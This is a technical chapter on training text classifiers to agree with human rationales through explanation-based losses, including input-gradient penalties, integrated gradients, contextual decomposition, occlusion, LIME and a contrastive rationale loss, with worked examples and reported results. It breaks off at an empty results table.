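Many classifiers have no attention weights for a loss to supervise. A developer can still train them on human rationales with a loss that compares an explainer's scores with the words people marked. The explainer can use gradients or, like LIME, the model's outputs on altered texts. Both kinds of loss work with more models than an attention loss does, but each still influences the model through one explainer's scores.

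### Penalties on input gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed a loss that penalises large gradients on irrelevant parts of the input. For a text with features *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and class probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_K, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}=\sum_d\Big(A_d\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k\Big)^2$$

Here *A* is 1 for a feature that someone has marked as irrelevant and 0 for any other. With human rationales, a developer could set *A* to 1 for every word outside the rationale.

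The loss does not constrain the gradients on the marked words. Ross and colleagues considered enlarging the gradients on relevant features, but nobody knows in advance how large these should be. When the classifier is confident, they should be small, even for a decisive word. With two classes, the slope of the probability with respect to the score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and only 0.0475 at 0.95.

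Using logarithms also ensures that the loss still penalizes a confident classifier for relying on irrelevant words. With two classes, the slope of the summed log probabilities is 1 − 2*p*, which is −0.9 at a probability of 0.95.

A linear score shows what the penalty does. Suppose the classifier computes *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*. The gradient of *s* with respect to feature *d* is simply its weight *w*_d. If the loss penalises the gradient of *s*, then its total over the training texts is

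$$\sum_d n_d\,w_d^2$$

where *n*_d is the number of texts in which feature *d* is marked as irrelevant. This is ridge regularisation, the standard method of keeping weights small, applied only to the features that annotators rejected and more strongly to those they rejected often. In the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting", it would shrink the weight of "Posting" and leave the weight of "church" alone. The version with log probabilities multiplies each text's share of the penalty by (1 − 2*p*)², or 0.81 at a probability of 0.95.

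A linear classifier has one weight per word, so if annotators mark "cold" as irrelevant in a review that mentions cold weather, the penalty also weakens "cold" in a review that calls the acting cold. In a neural network, the gradient for a word depends on the rest of the text, so training can in principle reduce the word's influence in one context and keep it in another.

Developers usually choose λ by accuracy on held-out texts, but that does not work for this loss if those texts contain the same misleading cue as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the classification loss and the explanation loss are about equal, which in most of their experiments meant a λ of 1,000. When they raised it much further, the model did no better than guessing. One possible reason is that the factor (1 − 2*p*)² removes the penalty for a classifier that predicts 0.5 for every text.

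They tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits. Each image had an added grey patch whose shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Ordinary training reached 55% accuracy on the test images, compared with 96% for the same network on unaltered digits. Adding a penalty on the patches raised accuracy to about 96%.

In their experiment with text, they trained a network on the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity and found that its gradients highlighted the same words as LIME, with similar weights. They then trained more networks in turn, penalising the words with the largest gradients in the previous network so that each new one had to use different words. Accuracy mostly remained high on the training posts but was unstable on the test posts. No annotator had marked any words, so the experiment gives little evidence about training on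 human rationales.

### Second derivatives and word vectors

Training adjusts the weights θ by following the gradient of the loss. When the loss itself contains a gradient, this calculation involves a second derivative:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\Big(\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}\Big)^2=2\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial^2 s}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}$$

Ordinary training requires computing how the score changes with each weight. The penalty also requires computing how the score's slope with respect to the input changes with each weight.

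According to *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019), every component of the network therefore has to be twice differentiable. In practice the requirement is looser. Ross and colleagues used networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. These units have a kink at zero and a second derivative of zero elsewhere. The penalty can still shrink the weights on either side of an active unit, because the slope is a product that includes those weights, but it provides no gradient for switching units on or off.

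A second difficulty, specific to text, is that a word is either present or absent, so its amount can't be increased slightly. Ross and colleagues avoided this problem by representing each post as 5,000 numbers, one per vocabulary word, that combine how often the word occurs in the post with how rare it is elsewhere. These numbers can vary continuously, but the representation discards word order and produces gradients even for words that are not in the post.

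Modern classifiers turn each token into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers, and the gradient is taken with respect to those numbers. An annotator can mark "great" as relevant but can't judge whether the 212th number in its vector is. Ross and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. To compare gradients with a rationale, a developer first has to combine each token's gradient values into a single score. The gradient also describes the effect of small changes to the vector, which usually produce vectors that don't correspond to any word.

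### Input × gradient as a loss

Input × gradient scores a token by multiplying its vector and gradient entry by entry and adding up the products. In a linear model, each product is exactly that feature's contribution to the output. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) chose this explainer to represent gradient methods because it needs only one backward pass per text. Ferreira and colleagues also trained with it, and note that a guided explainer must be differentiable and need little enough computation to run throughout training.

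The sum can hide some of a word's influence because positive and negative terms cancel. For example, if "great" has the vector (0.5, −1.0) and the gradient (0.8, 0.4), its score is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so a loss that pushes the score toward zero is already at its minimum. A Ross penalty on the gradient vector would still push both components toward zero, because their squares add up to 0.8.

Targets are harder to set for input × gradient scores than for attention weights, because the scores can be negative and need not add up to any fixed number. Ferreira and colleagues compared the scores directly with the ones and zeros of the rationale. If the rationale includes "great", a score of 0.2 for that word then counts as a large error, even if every other word has a score of zero. A loss that only compares ranks, such as the order loss, would not penalize this.

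### Integrated gradients and toxic comments

A gradient at a single point can also miss words that matter. Suppose a classifier gives a review a probability of 1 of being positive if it contains "great" or "loved". This probability is *f* = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), where each *x* is 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 otherwise. When both words are present, slightly reducing either *x* leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero.

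Integrated gradients solves this by averaging gradients along a path. The path runs from a baseline *x*′, an input chosen to carry no information, to the actual text:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the baseline is a text with neither word. Along the first half of the path, the output rises and each gradient is 1. Along the second half, the output is constant and each gradient is 0. Each word therefore gets a score of 0.5. The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline (here 1 − 0), a property called completeness. For a neural network, developers approximate the integral by calculating the gradient at points along the path, then add up the scores within each word vector.

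Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, used this explainer in a loss to stop a classifier from treating words such as "gay" as signs of a toxic comment. They listed such identity terms and penalised the squared difference between each term's score and a target of zero. Other words had no target. Humans therefore supplied a single word list for the whole task, which takes much less work to collect than a rationale for every text but cannot vary with context.

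They trained a convolutional network on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, of which 9.7% were toxic. They used 50 points along each path and a λ of one million. To measure bias, they built artificial sentences from templates such as "I am ___" and "I hate ___", filled with different identity terms. The table compares their loss with ordinary training and with a simpler method that replaces every identity term with the same placeholder.

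| Measure | Ordinary training | Placeholder | Integrated gradients loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on real comments | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.752 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.885 | 0.930 | 0.952 |
| Difference in false positive rates | 2.77 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Difference in false negative rates | 3.51 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The last two rows sum, over all identity terms, the gap between the error rate for sentences with that term and the overall error rate. The loss removed nearly all of this gap without lowering performance on real comments. The estimated probability that "I am gay" is toxic fell from 0.915 to 0.141, almost the same as for "I am straight" (0.144). Evidence from templates is limited, though, because real comments are more varied. Liu and Avci also acknowledge that the classifier learns to disregard identity terms even when someone uses one as an insult.

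In a second experiment, they used the loss in the opposite direction, setting a target of 1 for a list of toxic words. This helped considerably when the classifier was trained on only 1% or 5% of the training comments, but the advantage shrank with more data. With little data, however, simply labeling every comment that contained a listed word as toxic worked better than either classifier.

The target of 1 also conflicts with completeness. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the scores of the words in a comment cannot add up to more than 1. If a comment contains two listed words, both can reach the target only if the scores of the other words add up to −1 or less. Human rationales with several marked words raise the same problem, and dividing the target among the marked words would avoid it.

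Liu and Avci simplified the calculation by treating the word vectors along the path as constants. The explanation loss then changes the later layers directly, while only the classification loss updates the word vectors. This avoids computing some second derivatives, which is slow, but the loss still requires gradients at many points for every text.

### Contextual decomposition and its rules

Rieger and colleagues avoided second derivatives by using an explainer called contextual decomposition. It divides each number inside the network into a part β that comes from a chosen group of words and a part γ that comes from everything else. The division starts at the input and continues through each layer up to the class scores, where β is the group's score. This calculation runs forwards through the network, as the prediction does, so training only has to differentiate it once.

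Each type of layer needs a rule for dividing its output between the chosen word and the rest of the text. A layer that only multiplies and adds can process the two parts separately, although the rule must still assign its constant term. The output of a ReLU unit can be divided in more than one way. Suppose the chosen word contributes 2 and the rest of the text contributes −1.5, so the unit receives and passes on 0.5. One rule credits the word with what the unit would pass on if it received only the word's part, which is 2, leaving −1.5 for the rest of the text. Another rule credits the word with what it adds to the output produced by the rest of the text alone, which is 0.5, leaving 0 for the rest. Both divisions sum to the unit's output, but losses based on them would train the network differently.

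Rieger and colleagues describe their method as applicable to arbitrary neural networks, but *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) argues that the need for custom rules could make it difficult or impossible to use with attention-based networks. The formula for the loss is general, but a developer who adds a new type of layer must first find a rule for it. In an attention layer, a word affects both the attention weights and the vectors they multiply, so the rule must also divide the credit for their product between the two.

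In their main text experiment, Rieger and colleagues trained an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. They planted misleading words in the training sentences and tested the network on sentences without this bias. The loss penalized differences between the planted words' scores and a target of zero.

| Planted cue | Ordinary training | Contextual decomposition loss |
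|---|---|---|
| "text" in positive and "video" in negative sentences | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| "the" in one class and "a" in the other | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "she" in positive and "he" in negative sentences | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The figures are accuracies. For the last cue, they cover only test sentences that contain one of the pronouns, because the pronouns occur in about 2% of the training sentences. The improvements are large, but the researchers had planted the misleading words and so knew exactly which they were. A human rationale is less precise because it marks some words that support the label, but the unmarked words may include further evidence as well as misleading cues.

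One advantage of contextual decomposition over the Ross penalty is that it can score several features together. The researchers tested this on coloured digits, where colour identified the digit in training but was inverted in the test images. They penalised the scores of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. This raised accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, while the Ross penalty left it at 0.2%. On the digits with grey patches, where the misleading pixels are easy to locate, the Ross penalty reached 99.0% and contextual decomposition 97.2%. For text, this suggests that a penalty on single words suits cues such as "Posting" better than cues that combine ordinary words.

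### Masking one word at a time

The simplest explainer that alters the input hides one word and measures how much the score changes. If *s*(*x*) is the score for the full text and *s*(*x* \ *w*) is the score with word *w* hidden, the word's score is

$$\phi(w)=s(x)-s(x\setminus w)$$

The explanation is the difference between two outputs, so its gradient with respect to the model's weights is the difference between those outputs' gradients. Training needs no second derivatives, attention weights or layer-specific rules.

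Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used this idea with BERT. They penalised the squared scores of 25 group identifiers, such as "muslim" and "black", so that the classifier would have to rely on the surrounding words. They tried the simple difference, called occlusion, and a version called sampling and occlusion, which averages the difference over texts in which a language model has randomly replaced the neighbouring words. The averaged score measures what the word contributes by itself, so the penalty leaves the classifier free to use the word in combination with its context.

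They trained the classifier on 24,353 posts from the social network Gab. To count false alarms, they also tested it on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mention the groups, assuming that none contained hate speech.

| Training | F1 on Gab posts | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 77.8% |
| Group identifiers removed from all texts | 63.4 | 89.8% |
| Occlusion loss, weight 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4% |
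| Sampling and occlusion loss, weight 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2% |
| Sampling and occlusion loss, weight 1.0 | 66.7 | 90.1% |

The occlusion loss had little more effect than removing the words. With a weight of 1.0, the sampling and occlusion loss reduced false alarms as much as removal did, and its F1 was about three points higher. With a weight of 0.1, its F1 was 1.6 points higher than with ordinary training, but this difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 3.1 across the ten runs of ordinary BERT. Both losses use altered inputs and the same word list but produced different classifiers, so the definition of the word score matters.

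### How LIME can serve as a loss

LIME also uses outputs on altered texts, but it fits a linear model to many of them at once. It may seem unsuitable for training because each explanation requires a separate fit, and such a procedure can be an obstacle. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) discusses explanations that approximate a neural network with a decision tree. Building the tree is not differentiable, so researchers who wanted networks with simple trees had to train a second network to predict the tree's depth.

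LIME's linear fit does have such a formula. Suppose LIME makes *n* altered copies of a text. Let *z*_ij be 1 if copy *i* contains word *j* and 0 if not, let *y*_i be the classifier's probability for copy *i*, and let π_i be the weight of the copy. In its standard form, as Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set it out, LIME finds the coefficients β that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_j\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\rho\,\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

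The last term is a small ridge penalty of strength ρ. This is weighted ridge regression, and its solution is

$$\beta=(Z^\top\Pi Z+\rho I)^{-1}Z^\top\Pi\,y=My$$

Here *Z* is the table of the *z*_ij with a column of ones for the intercept, and Π is a diagonal matrix of the weights π_i. The matrix *M* depends only on which words each copy contains and on how much the copy counts. It does not depend on the classifier. Once LIME has drawn the copies, every word's score is therefore a fixed weighted sum of the classifier's outputs:

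$$\beta_j=\sum_i M_{ji}\,y_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\partial\beta_j}{\partial\theta}=\sum_i M_{ji}\,\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial\theta}$$

The gradients on the right are those that ordinary training calculates for any text. A developer can run the altered copies through the network, multiply the outputs by *M*, compare the result with the rationale and train on the difference. Mardaoui and Garreau prove the closely related property that, when LIME uses many copies, its explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of its explanations of each. The same reasoning applies to Kernel SHAP, which solves the same kind of regression with different weights.

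Standard LIME software does not let gradients pass from an explanation back to the classifier. According to the LIME package's documentation, one of its functions takes a matrix of probabilities, fits a ridge regression with the scikit-learn library and returns each word's weight as a plain floating-point number. Neural network software can only calculate gradients through operations it has recorded, and it has no record of how these weights depend on the network. A loss based on the weights still appears in the training log and may change over time, but its gradient is zero, so the classifier trains as though the loss were absent. To train with such a loss, developers have to rewrite the regression inside the neural network software.

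The package also selects words by default. If the user requests at most six words, it adds them to the regression one at a time. Otherwise, it fits all the words and keeps those with the largest weights. Because the selection depends on the classifier's outputs, the scores are no longer a fixed linear function of those outputs. A word just below the cut-off has a score of zero, which gives training no information about how to return it to the selection. A LIME loss should therefore use all the words, which the package allows. Mardaoui and Garreau also leave word selection out of their analysis.

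*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses four explainers in its training loss. One is LIME, with 128 altered copies of each text, but the published algorithm does not specify how gradients pass through LIME's regression.

### A two-word example

Suppose a text has two words and the classifier gives these probabilities for the positive class: 0.9 with both words, 0.8 with only the first, 0.4 with only the second and 0.3 with neither. With one copy of each kind, equal weights and no ridge term, each score is the word's average effect with and without the other word:

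$$\beta_1=\tfrac12\big[(0.9-0.4)+(0.8-0.3)\big]=0.5$$

$$\beta_2=\tfrac12\big[(0.9-0.8)+(0.4-0.3)\big]=0.1$$

The intercept is 0.3, and the linear model fits all four outputs exactly. For example, 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.9.

Now suppose the text is positive and only the first word is in the rationale. A simple loss would be the square of the second word's score, which is 0.01. The table gives the slope of this loss with respect to each output and shows what would happen if training could change the outputs directly, with a step of 0.5 times the slope.

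| Words in the copy | Output | Slope of the loss | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| First only | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.85 |
| Second only | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Neither | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.35 |

The step lowers the output for copies that contain the second word and raises it for those that do not. Afterwards, the second word no longer affects the output, so its score is zero, while the first word's score is still 0.5. Real training cannot move the four outputs independently, because it changes network weights that they all share.

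The probability for the full text also falls from 0.9 to 0.85, so the classification loss rises from 0.105 to 0.163. The two losses conflict here because the second word was helping the classifier reach the correct label. Training has to compensate by strengthening the first word's effect.

A developer could encourage this by adding a target of 1 for the first word, using the loss (β₁ − 1)² + β₂². The slopes become −0.4, −0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, in the order of the table, so training would raise the output for both copies with the first word and lower it for the other two. The loss reaches zero only when the outputs are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which unreasonably requires the classifier to be certain that an empty text is negative. A smaller target or a loss on the ranking of the words would be less extreme.

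A word can also have a LIME score of zero and still influence the output. Suppose the four outputs were 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5. The second word then adds 0.2 when the first word is present and subtracts 0.2 when it is absent. These effects cancel, so the second word's LIME score is zero. Yet removing it from the full text would lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.7. A loss on the occlusion score would therefore penalise this classifier, but a loss on LIME scores would not.

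### What LIME's settings change

LIME's scores depend on several settings as well as on the classifier. For each altered copy of a text, LIME randomly chooses how many words to remove and then which ones, as *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) also describes. It removes every occurrence of a chosen word, so it cannot represent an annotator's decision to mark only one of them.

The weight of a copy depends only on the share *t* of distinct words that are missing:

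$$\pi=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\Big)$$

With the default bandwidth ν of 0.25, a copy that has lost half its words counts about half as much as the original, and an empty copy counts for almost nothing. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose ν. In one of their examples, the score for the word "came" is negative when ν is about 0.1 and positive when ν is above 0.2. If a loss used this explainer, the choice of ν would determine whether training treats "came" as evidence for or against the class.

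Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments use the default of 5,000 copies, which makes the ridge term negligible for texts of a few dozen words. Training with that many copies of every text is rarely practical. With fewer copies, the scores vary more between random draws, which makes the loss noisier. Longer texts increase this variation because there are more coefficients to estimate.

### What "agnostic" means for these losses

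The losses in this section make different assumptions about the model and leave different choices to the developer.

| Loss based on | What the model must provide | Choices that affect the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ross penalty | Input gradients that training can differentiate again | Log probabilities or another output |
| Input × gradient | The same | How to combine the numbers in a word vector, target size |
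| Integrated gradients | The same, at many points along a path | Baseline, number of points |
| Contextual decomposition | A division rule for every type of layer | The rules themselves |
| Occlusion | Outputs for the full text and for a text with one word hidden | How to hide a word, whether to vary its context |
| LIME | Outputs for many altered copies | Number of copies, their weights, word selection |

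Gradient losses need only a differentiable model. Contextual decomposition depends more on the architecture, since it needs to know what each layer does.

A LIME loss is fully model-agnostic. A developer can calculate it even for a random forest, and can choose between several forests by comparing their total losses. But minimizing the loss by gradient descent requires outputs that are differentiable with respect to the model's weights, as they are in a neural network.

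All of these losses depend on the explainer used. With LIME, even the developer's choice of bandwidth affects what the classifier learns. In the example where the second word's effects cancel out, the LIME loss is already at its minimum but the occlusion loss is not, so a classifier can minimize the loss for one explainer and still rely on an unmarked word according to another.

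## A contrastive loss that uses only the model's outputs

A developer can also steer a classifier without computing any explanation during training. The developer gives the classifier altered versions of a text, such as a review without its marked words or the marked words alone, and trains it so that its scores for these versions differ in a specified way. The contrastive rationale loss of Resck and colleagues works this way. Two older methods applied the same idea by adding altered texts to the training data.

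### Contrast examples without the rationale

In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) trained a support vector machine on film reviews. This is a linear classifier, which here calls a review positive if the weights of its words add up to more than zero. From each review *x*, they made several contrast examples *v* by deleting one marked phrase at a time. The classifier should be less sure of its answer without the phrase, so for a positive review they required

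$$w\cdot x-w\cdot v\;\geq\;\mu\,(1-\xi)$$

Here *w* holds the word weights and μ is the desired margin. The nonnegative number ξ lets the classifier fall short of the margin at a penalty. For a negative review, the score must rise by the same margin when the phrase is removed.

Because the score is a sum, the left side is the total weight of the deleted words. Suppose "great" has a weight of 0.6, "loved" 0.5, the exclamation mark 0.4 and all other words zero. "This film is great and I loved it!" then scores 1.5, or 0.9 without "great". If μ is 1, the difference of 0.6 is 0.4 too small, so training either accepts a penalty for the shortfall or gives "great" more weight. The constraint does not act on the exclamation mark. But a support vector machine also keeps its weights small, and once "great" and "loved" provide a high enough score, it can shrink the weight of the exclamation mark.

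With 1,600 training reviews, the contrast examples raised accuracy on 200 test reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. When only half of the training reviews had rationales, accuracy was 91.7%. Marking rationales roughly doubled the time per review for three of the four annotators whom Zaidan and colleagues timed.

They also trained ordinary support vector machines on parts of the reviews. Deleting all the marked phrases from the training reviews lowered accuracy, and keeping only the marked phrases lowered it even more. Rationales were therefore a useful addition to the full texts but could not replace them. For the same reason, the contrastive rationale loss must be combined with a classification loss.

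### Counterexamples with irrelevant words changed

Contrast examples remove words that matter, whereas CAIPI, the method in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019), changes words that should not matter. The classifier picks a text, predicts its label and shows the user an explanation from LIME or another explainer. If the label is right but the explanation highlights an irrelevant word, the user marks that word. CAIPI then adds copies of the text to the training data, with the word replaced and the label unchanged.

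For example, if LIME highlights the exclamation mark in the positive review, CAIPI could add copies that end in a full stop or a question mark, all labelled positive. For a linear classifier, two copies that lie exactly on the margin have equal scores, *w*·*x*₁ = *w*·*x*₂, so *w*·(*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 0. This means the classifier gives no weight to their difference in punctuation.

The method works well when someone knows exactly which features are irrelevant. Teso and Kersting tested it on pictures of clothing with a misleading grey patch, similar to the digit images that Ross and colleagues used. Test accuracy was 48.2% with ordinary training, 82.1% with one counterexample per training image and 85.8% with five. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues reached 85.3%. Using five counterexamples per image makes the training set six times as large but doesn't require second derivatives.

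The evidence on text is weaker. On the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, corrections brought LIME's explanations closer to the relevant words. But the corrections came from a program simulating the user, and an automatic procedure had chosen about a fifth of the words as relevant.

Adding training data works for any classifier, including a random forest, so CAIPI is fully model-agnostic. It also works with any explainer, but the choice matters because users correct only the errors the explainer shows them. In *Semantic Interactive Learning for Text Classification*, Kiefer, Hoffmann and Schmid criticise such feedback as "destructive" because it can only stop a classifier from using a feature. A human rationale also indicates which features the classifier should use.

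### The contrastive rationale loss

Resck and colleagues give the classifier the rationale by itself and compare its score with the scores for random words from the same text. For a text with correct class *y*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=-\ln\frac{e^{s_y(r)}}{e^{s_y(r)}+e^{s_y(u_1)}+\dots+e^{s_y(u_q)}}$$

- *r* is the rationale, as a short text of its own.
- *u*₁ to *u*_q are the negative rationales, sets of words drawn at random from the same text. Each has as many words as the rationale. Most of the experiments use two of them, and some use five.
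- *s*_y is the classifier's score for the correct class before the softmax that turns class scores into probabilities.

Training averages this loss over all texts that have a rationale.

The formula resembles cross-entropy, except that it compares the scores of several texts for one class instead of the scores of several classes for one text. The loss is small when the rationale scores much higher than the random words.

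For instance, suppose the rationale of a positive review has a positive-class score of 1.0 and two random word sets have scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The exponentials are 2.718, 1.649 and 1.221, which sum to 5.588. The rationale's share is 0.486, so the loss is −ln 0.486 = 0.721. If the rationale's score rises to 2.0, its share rises to 0.720 and the loss falls to 0.328. If all three scores were equal, the loss would be ln 3, or 1.099.

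The slope of the loss with respect to each score shows what training does.

| Text | Score | Share of the exponentials | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | 1.0 | 0.486 | −0.514 |
| First random set | 0.5 | 0.295 | 0.295 |
| Second random set | 0.2 | 0.219 | 0.219 |

Training raises the rationale's score and lowers the scores of the random sets, especially the higher-scoring one. As the rationale's score rises further above the other two, all three slopes shrink towards zero.

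*Balancing Performance and Explanation Plausibility* (Resck, 2024) leaves explainers out of the loss because a model that learns to output the explanations people want may not reason in that way. The researchers use LIME and SHAP only after training, to compare explanations with human rationales. They expect these explanations to improve because the classifier itself should depend more on the marked words. Two separate issues are whether LIME can detect such a change and the ethical objection that developers should not pursue plausibility at all.

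### What the loss leaves open

Resck describes the aim as training the model to predict the correct class from the correct rationale, and not from wrong ones. The formula is a weaker requirement, because it contains the score of only one class. If the rationale has a positive score of 2.0 and a negative score of 3.0, the classifier would label it negative with a probability of 0.73, but the loss would still be 0.328. Only the classification loss compares the classes, and it uses complete texts.

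Training can even lower the contrastive loss without changing any prediction, because the softmax depends only on differences between class scores. Suppose "great" scores 1 for positive and −1 for negative, while "film" scores 0 for both. If "great" is the rationale and "film" is the only random set, the loss is 0.313. Adding 1 to both class scores of "great" lowers the loss to 0.127, but the probability that "great" is positive remains 0.88. Training could do the same for every emotional word, whichever class it supports, and LIME's explanations of the probabilities would not change. Resck and colleagues penalise large weights, which discourages this but does not rule it out.

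Class biases, the constants that the classifier adds to each class's score for every text, also don't affect the loss. A bias multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so it cancels out, as it does in the difference that Zaidan and colleagues constrain. That leaves only the classification loss to determine how readily the classifier chooses each class, so when that loss has a very small weight, little keeps the classes in balance.

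Random word sets can also include words from the rationale. Resck gives the example "This is a great movie!", where the rationale is "great movie" and the random sets are "This a" and "This great". If a simple classifier has one weight per word and all weights start at zero, each of the three sets has a share of one third. A word's weight then changes in proportion to 1 if the word is in the rationale, or 0 if it isn't, minus one third for each of the three sets that contains it.

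| Word | In the rationale | Sets that contain it | Direction of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| movie | yes | 1 | +2/3 |
| great | yes | 2 | +1/3 |
| a | no | 1 | −1/3 |
| this | no | 2 | −2/3 |

For this draw, the neutral word "movie" gains twice as much as "great". Such accidents partly cancel out over many texts and draws, but overlap is common in short texts. In the tweet dataset, about 27% of the words in a typical random set belong to the rationale, compared with about 14% for HateXplain and 8% for film reviews. If an annotator marks a whole tweet, every random set of that length is identical to the rationale, so the loss stays at 1.099 and provides no training signal.

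Another possible shortcut is grammar. A model that processes words in context might give higher scores to fluent phrases such as "Great movie" than to fragments such as "This a", without learning which words support the label. Random phrases of neighbouring words would be a stricter comparison.

### The logistic-regression case

Logistic regression is a linear classifier that turns a text into a fixed vector *x* and has one weight vector θ for each class. The score for class *k* is θ_k·*x*. The contrastive loss becomes

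$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=-\,\theta_y\cdot r+\ln\Big(e^{\theta_y\cdot r}+\sum_{j=1}^{q}e^{\theta_y\cdot u_j}\Big)$$

where *r* and *u*_j are now the vectors of the rationale and the random sets. The gradient with respect to θ_y is the weighted average of all these vectors, with the shares from the example as weights, minus the vector of the rationale. Each training step therefore moves θ_y towards the rationale and away from the average.

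Suppose the rationale's vector is (1.0, 0.2), the random sets have vectors (0.2, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.5), and θ_y starts at zero. Each share is then one third, so the average vector is (0.5, 0.5), and θ_y moves in the direction (0.5, −0.3). The classifier gives more weight to the first feature, which is strong in the rationale, and less to the second.

This resembles contrastive learning, which trains a network to move the vectors of related examples closer together and those of unrelated examples farther apart. Here, however, the example vectors are fixed and training changes only θ_y.

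The loss is also convex in the weights, because its first term is linear and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions is convex. A convex function never curves downwards, so any minimum an optimiser finds is the lowest point overall. Cross-entropy for logistic regression is convex too, so any sum of the two losses with positive coefficients is also convex.

### Conflicting losses and Pareto-optimal models

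The total loss is *w*₁ times the classification loss plus *w*₂ times the contrastive loss, and the two weights add up to one. If the losses conflict, no model minimises both, so the sensible candidates are the Pareto-optimal models. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model is at least as good on both losses and better on one. These models form the Pareto frontier.

Two theorems connect the weights to this frontier. According to the first, if both weights are positive, minimising the weighted sum gives a Pareto-optimal model. If another model were at least as good on both losses and better on one, it would have a lower weighted sum, so the original model would not have minimised it.

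The second theorem says that, if the problem is convex, some choice of weights leads to every Pareto-optimal model. Without convexity, this can fail. Suppose only three models exist, with these losses:

| Model | Classification loss | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Model C is Pareto-optimal, since neither A nor B is better on both losses. Its weighted sum is 0.7 for any weights. With equal weights, A and B both have a sum of 0.6, and with unequal weights one of them has an even lower sum. Minimizing the weighted sum therefore never selects C, although a developer might prefer it as a compromise.

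### How NISE chooses the weights

Trying evenly spaced weights can waste effort, because many of them may give nearly the same model. Resck and colleagues used NISE (non-inferior set estimation), a solver from the 1970s that chooses the next weights using the models it has already found. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (Raimundo, Ferreira and Von Zuben, 2023) describes the procedure.

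NISE first minimises each loss separately. Suppose this gives one model with a classification loss of 0.30 and a contrastive loss of 0.15, and another with 0.50 and 0.05. NISE then chooses the weights that give both models the same weighted sum of losses. The classification losses differ by 0.20 and the contrastive losses by 0.10, so *w*₁ has to be half of *w*₂, which gives weights of 1/3 and 2/3. Both models then have a weighted sum of 0.20.

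The optimiser trains a model with these weights. It might find one with losses of 0.36 and 0.08, for a weighted sum of 0.173. This point lies below the line and forms a new pair with each of its two neighbours. For each pair, NISE calculates how far below the connecting line the frontier could still lie, given the minima already found. It continues with the pair that has the largest gap, so it trains new models where the shape of the frontier is least certain. Resck and colleagues used NISE to find 30 models.

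The guarantee that NISE can represent the whole frontier depends on convexity and on the optimiser finding the true minimum for each pair of weights, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network. Raimundo and colleagues report that their extension still gives a useful approximation for some non-convex problems, but it can miss models like C.

Resck and colleagues therefore froze the language model and trained only the final classification layer of their neural networks. The frozen model turns each text into a vector, and the final layer is a logistic regression on that vector, so both losses are convex. Training is also deterministic, and the language model has to process each training text, rationale and random set only once.

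A limitation is that the training changes only how the final layer weighs the numbers in the vector, not how the network processes a text. If the frozen model has mixed information from a marked word and a misleading word into the same numbers, the final layer may be unable to separate them. Resck and colleagues acknowledge that removing a network's shortcuts would require updating most of its weights. The contrastive loss can train a whole network with any fixed pair of weights, but they do not test this in their main experiments.

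### Results for three models and three datasets

The experiments cover two smaller versions of BERT, DistilBERT and BERT-Mini, and a logistic regression on TF-IDF vectors, which count the words in a text and give rare words more weight. The datasets are film reviews, positive and negative tweets, and HateXplain without its "offensive" class. In HateXplain, only the hateful posts have rationales, so the contrastive loss trains only the score for hate speech.

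The table compares one selected model for each combination with the same model after ordinary training. All changes are in percentage points except those for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Higher is better for both of these metrics. The explainer is LIME, and there are two random sets per text.

| Dataset | Model | *w*₁ | Accuracy | AUPRC | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
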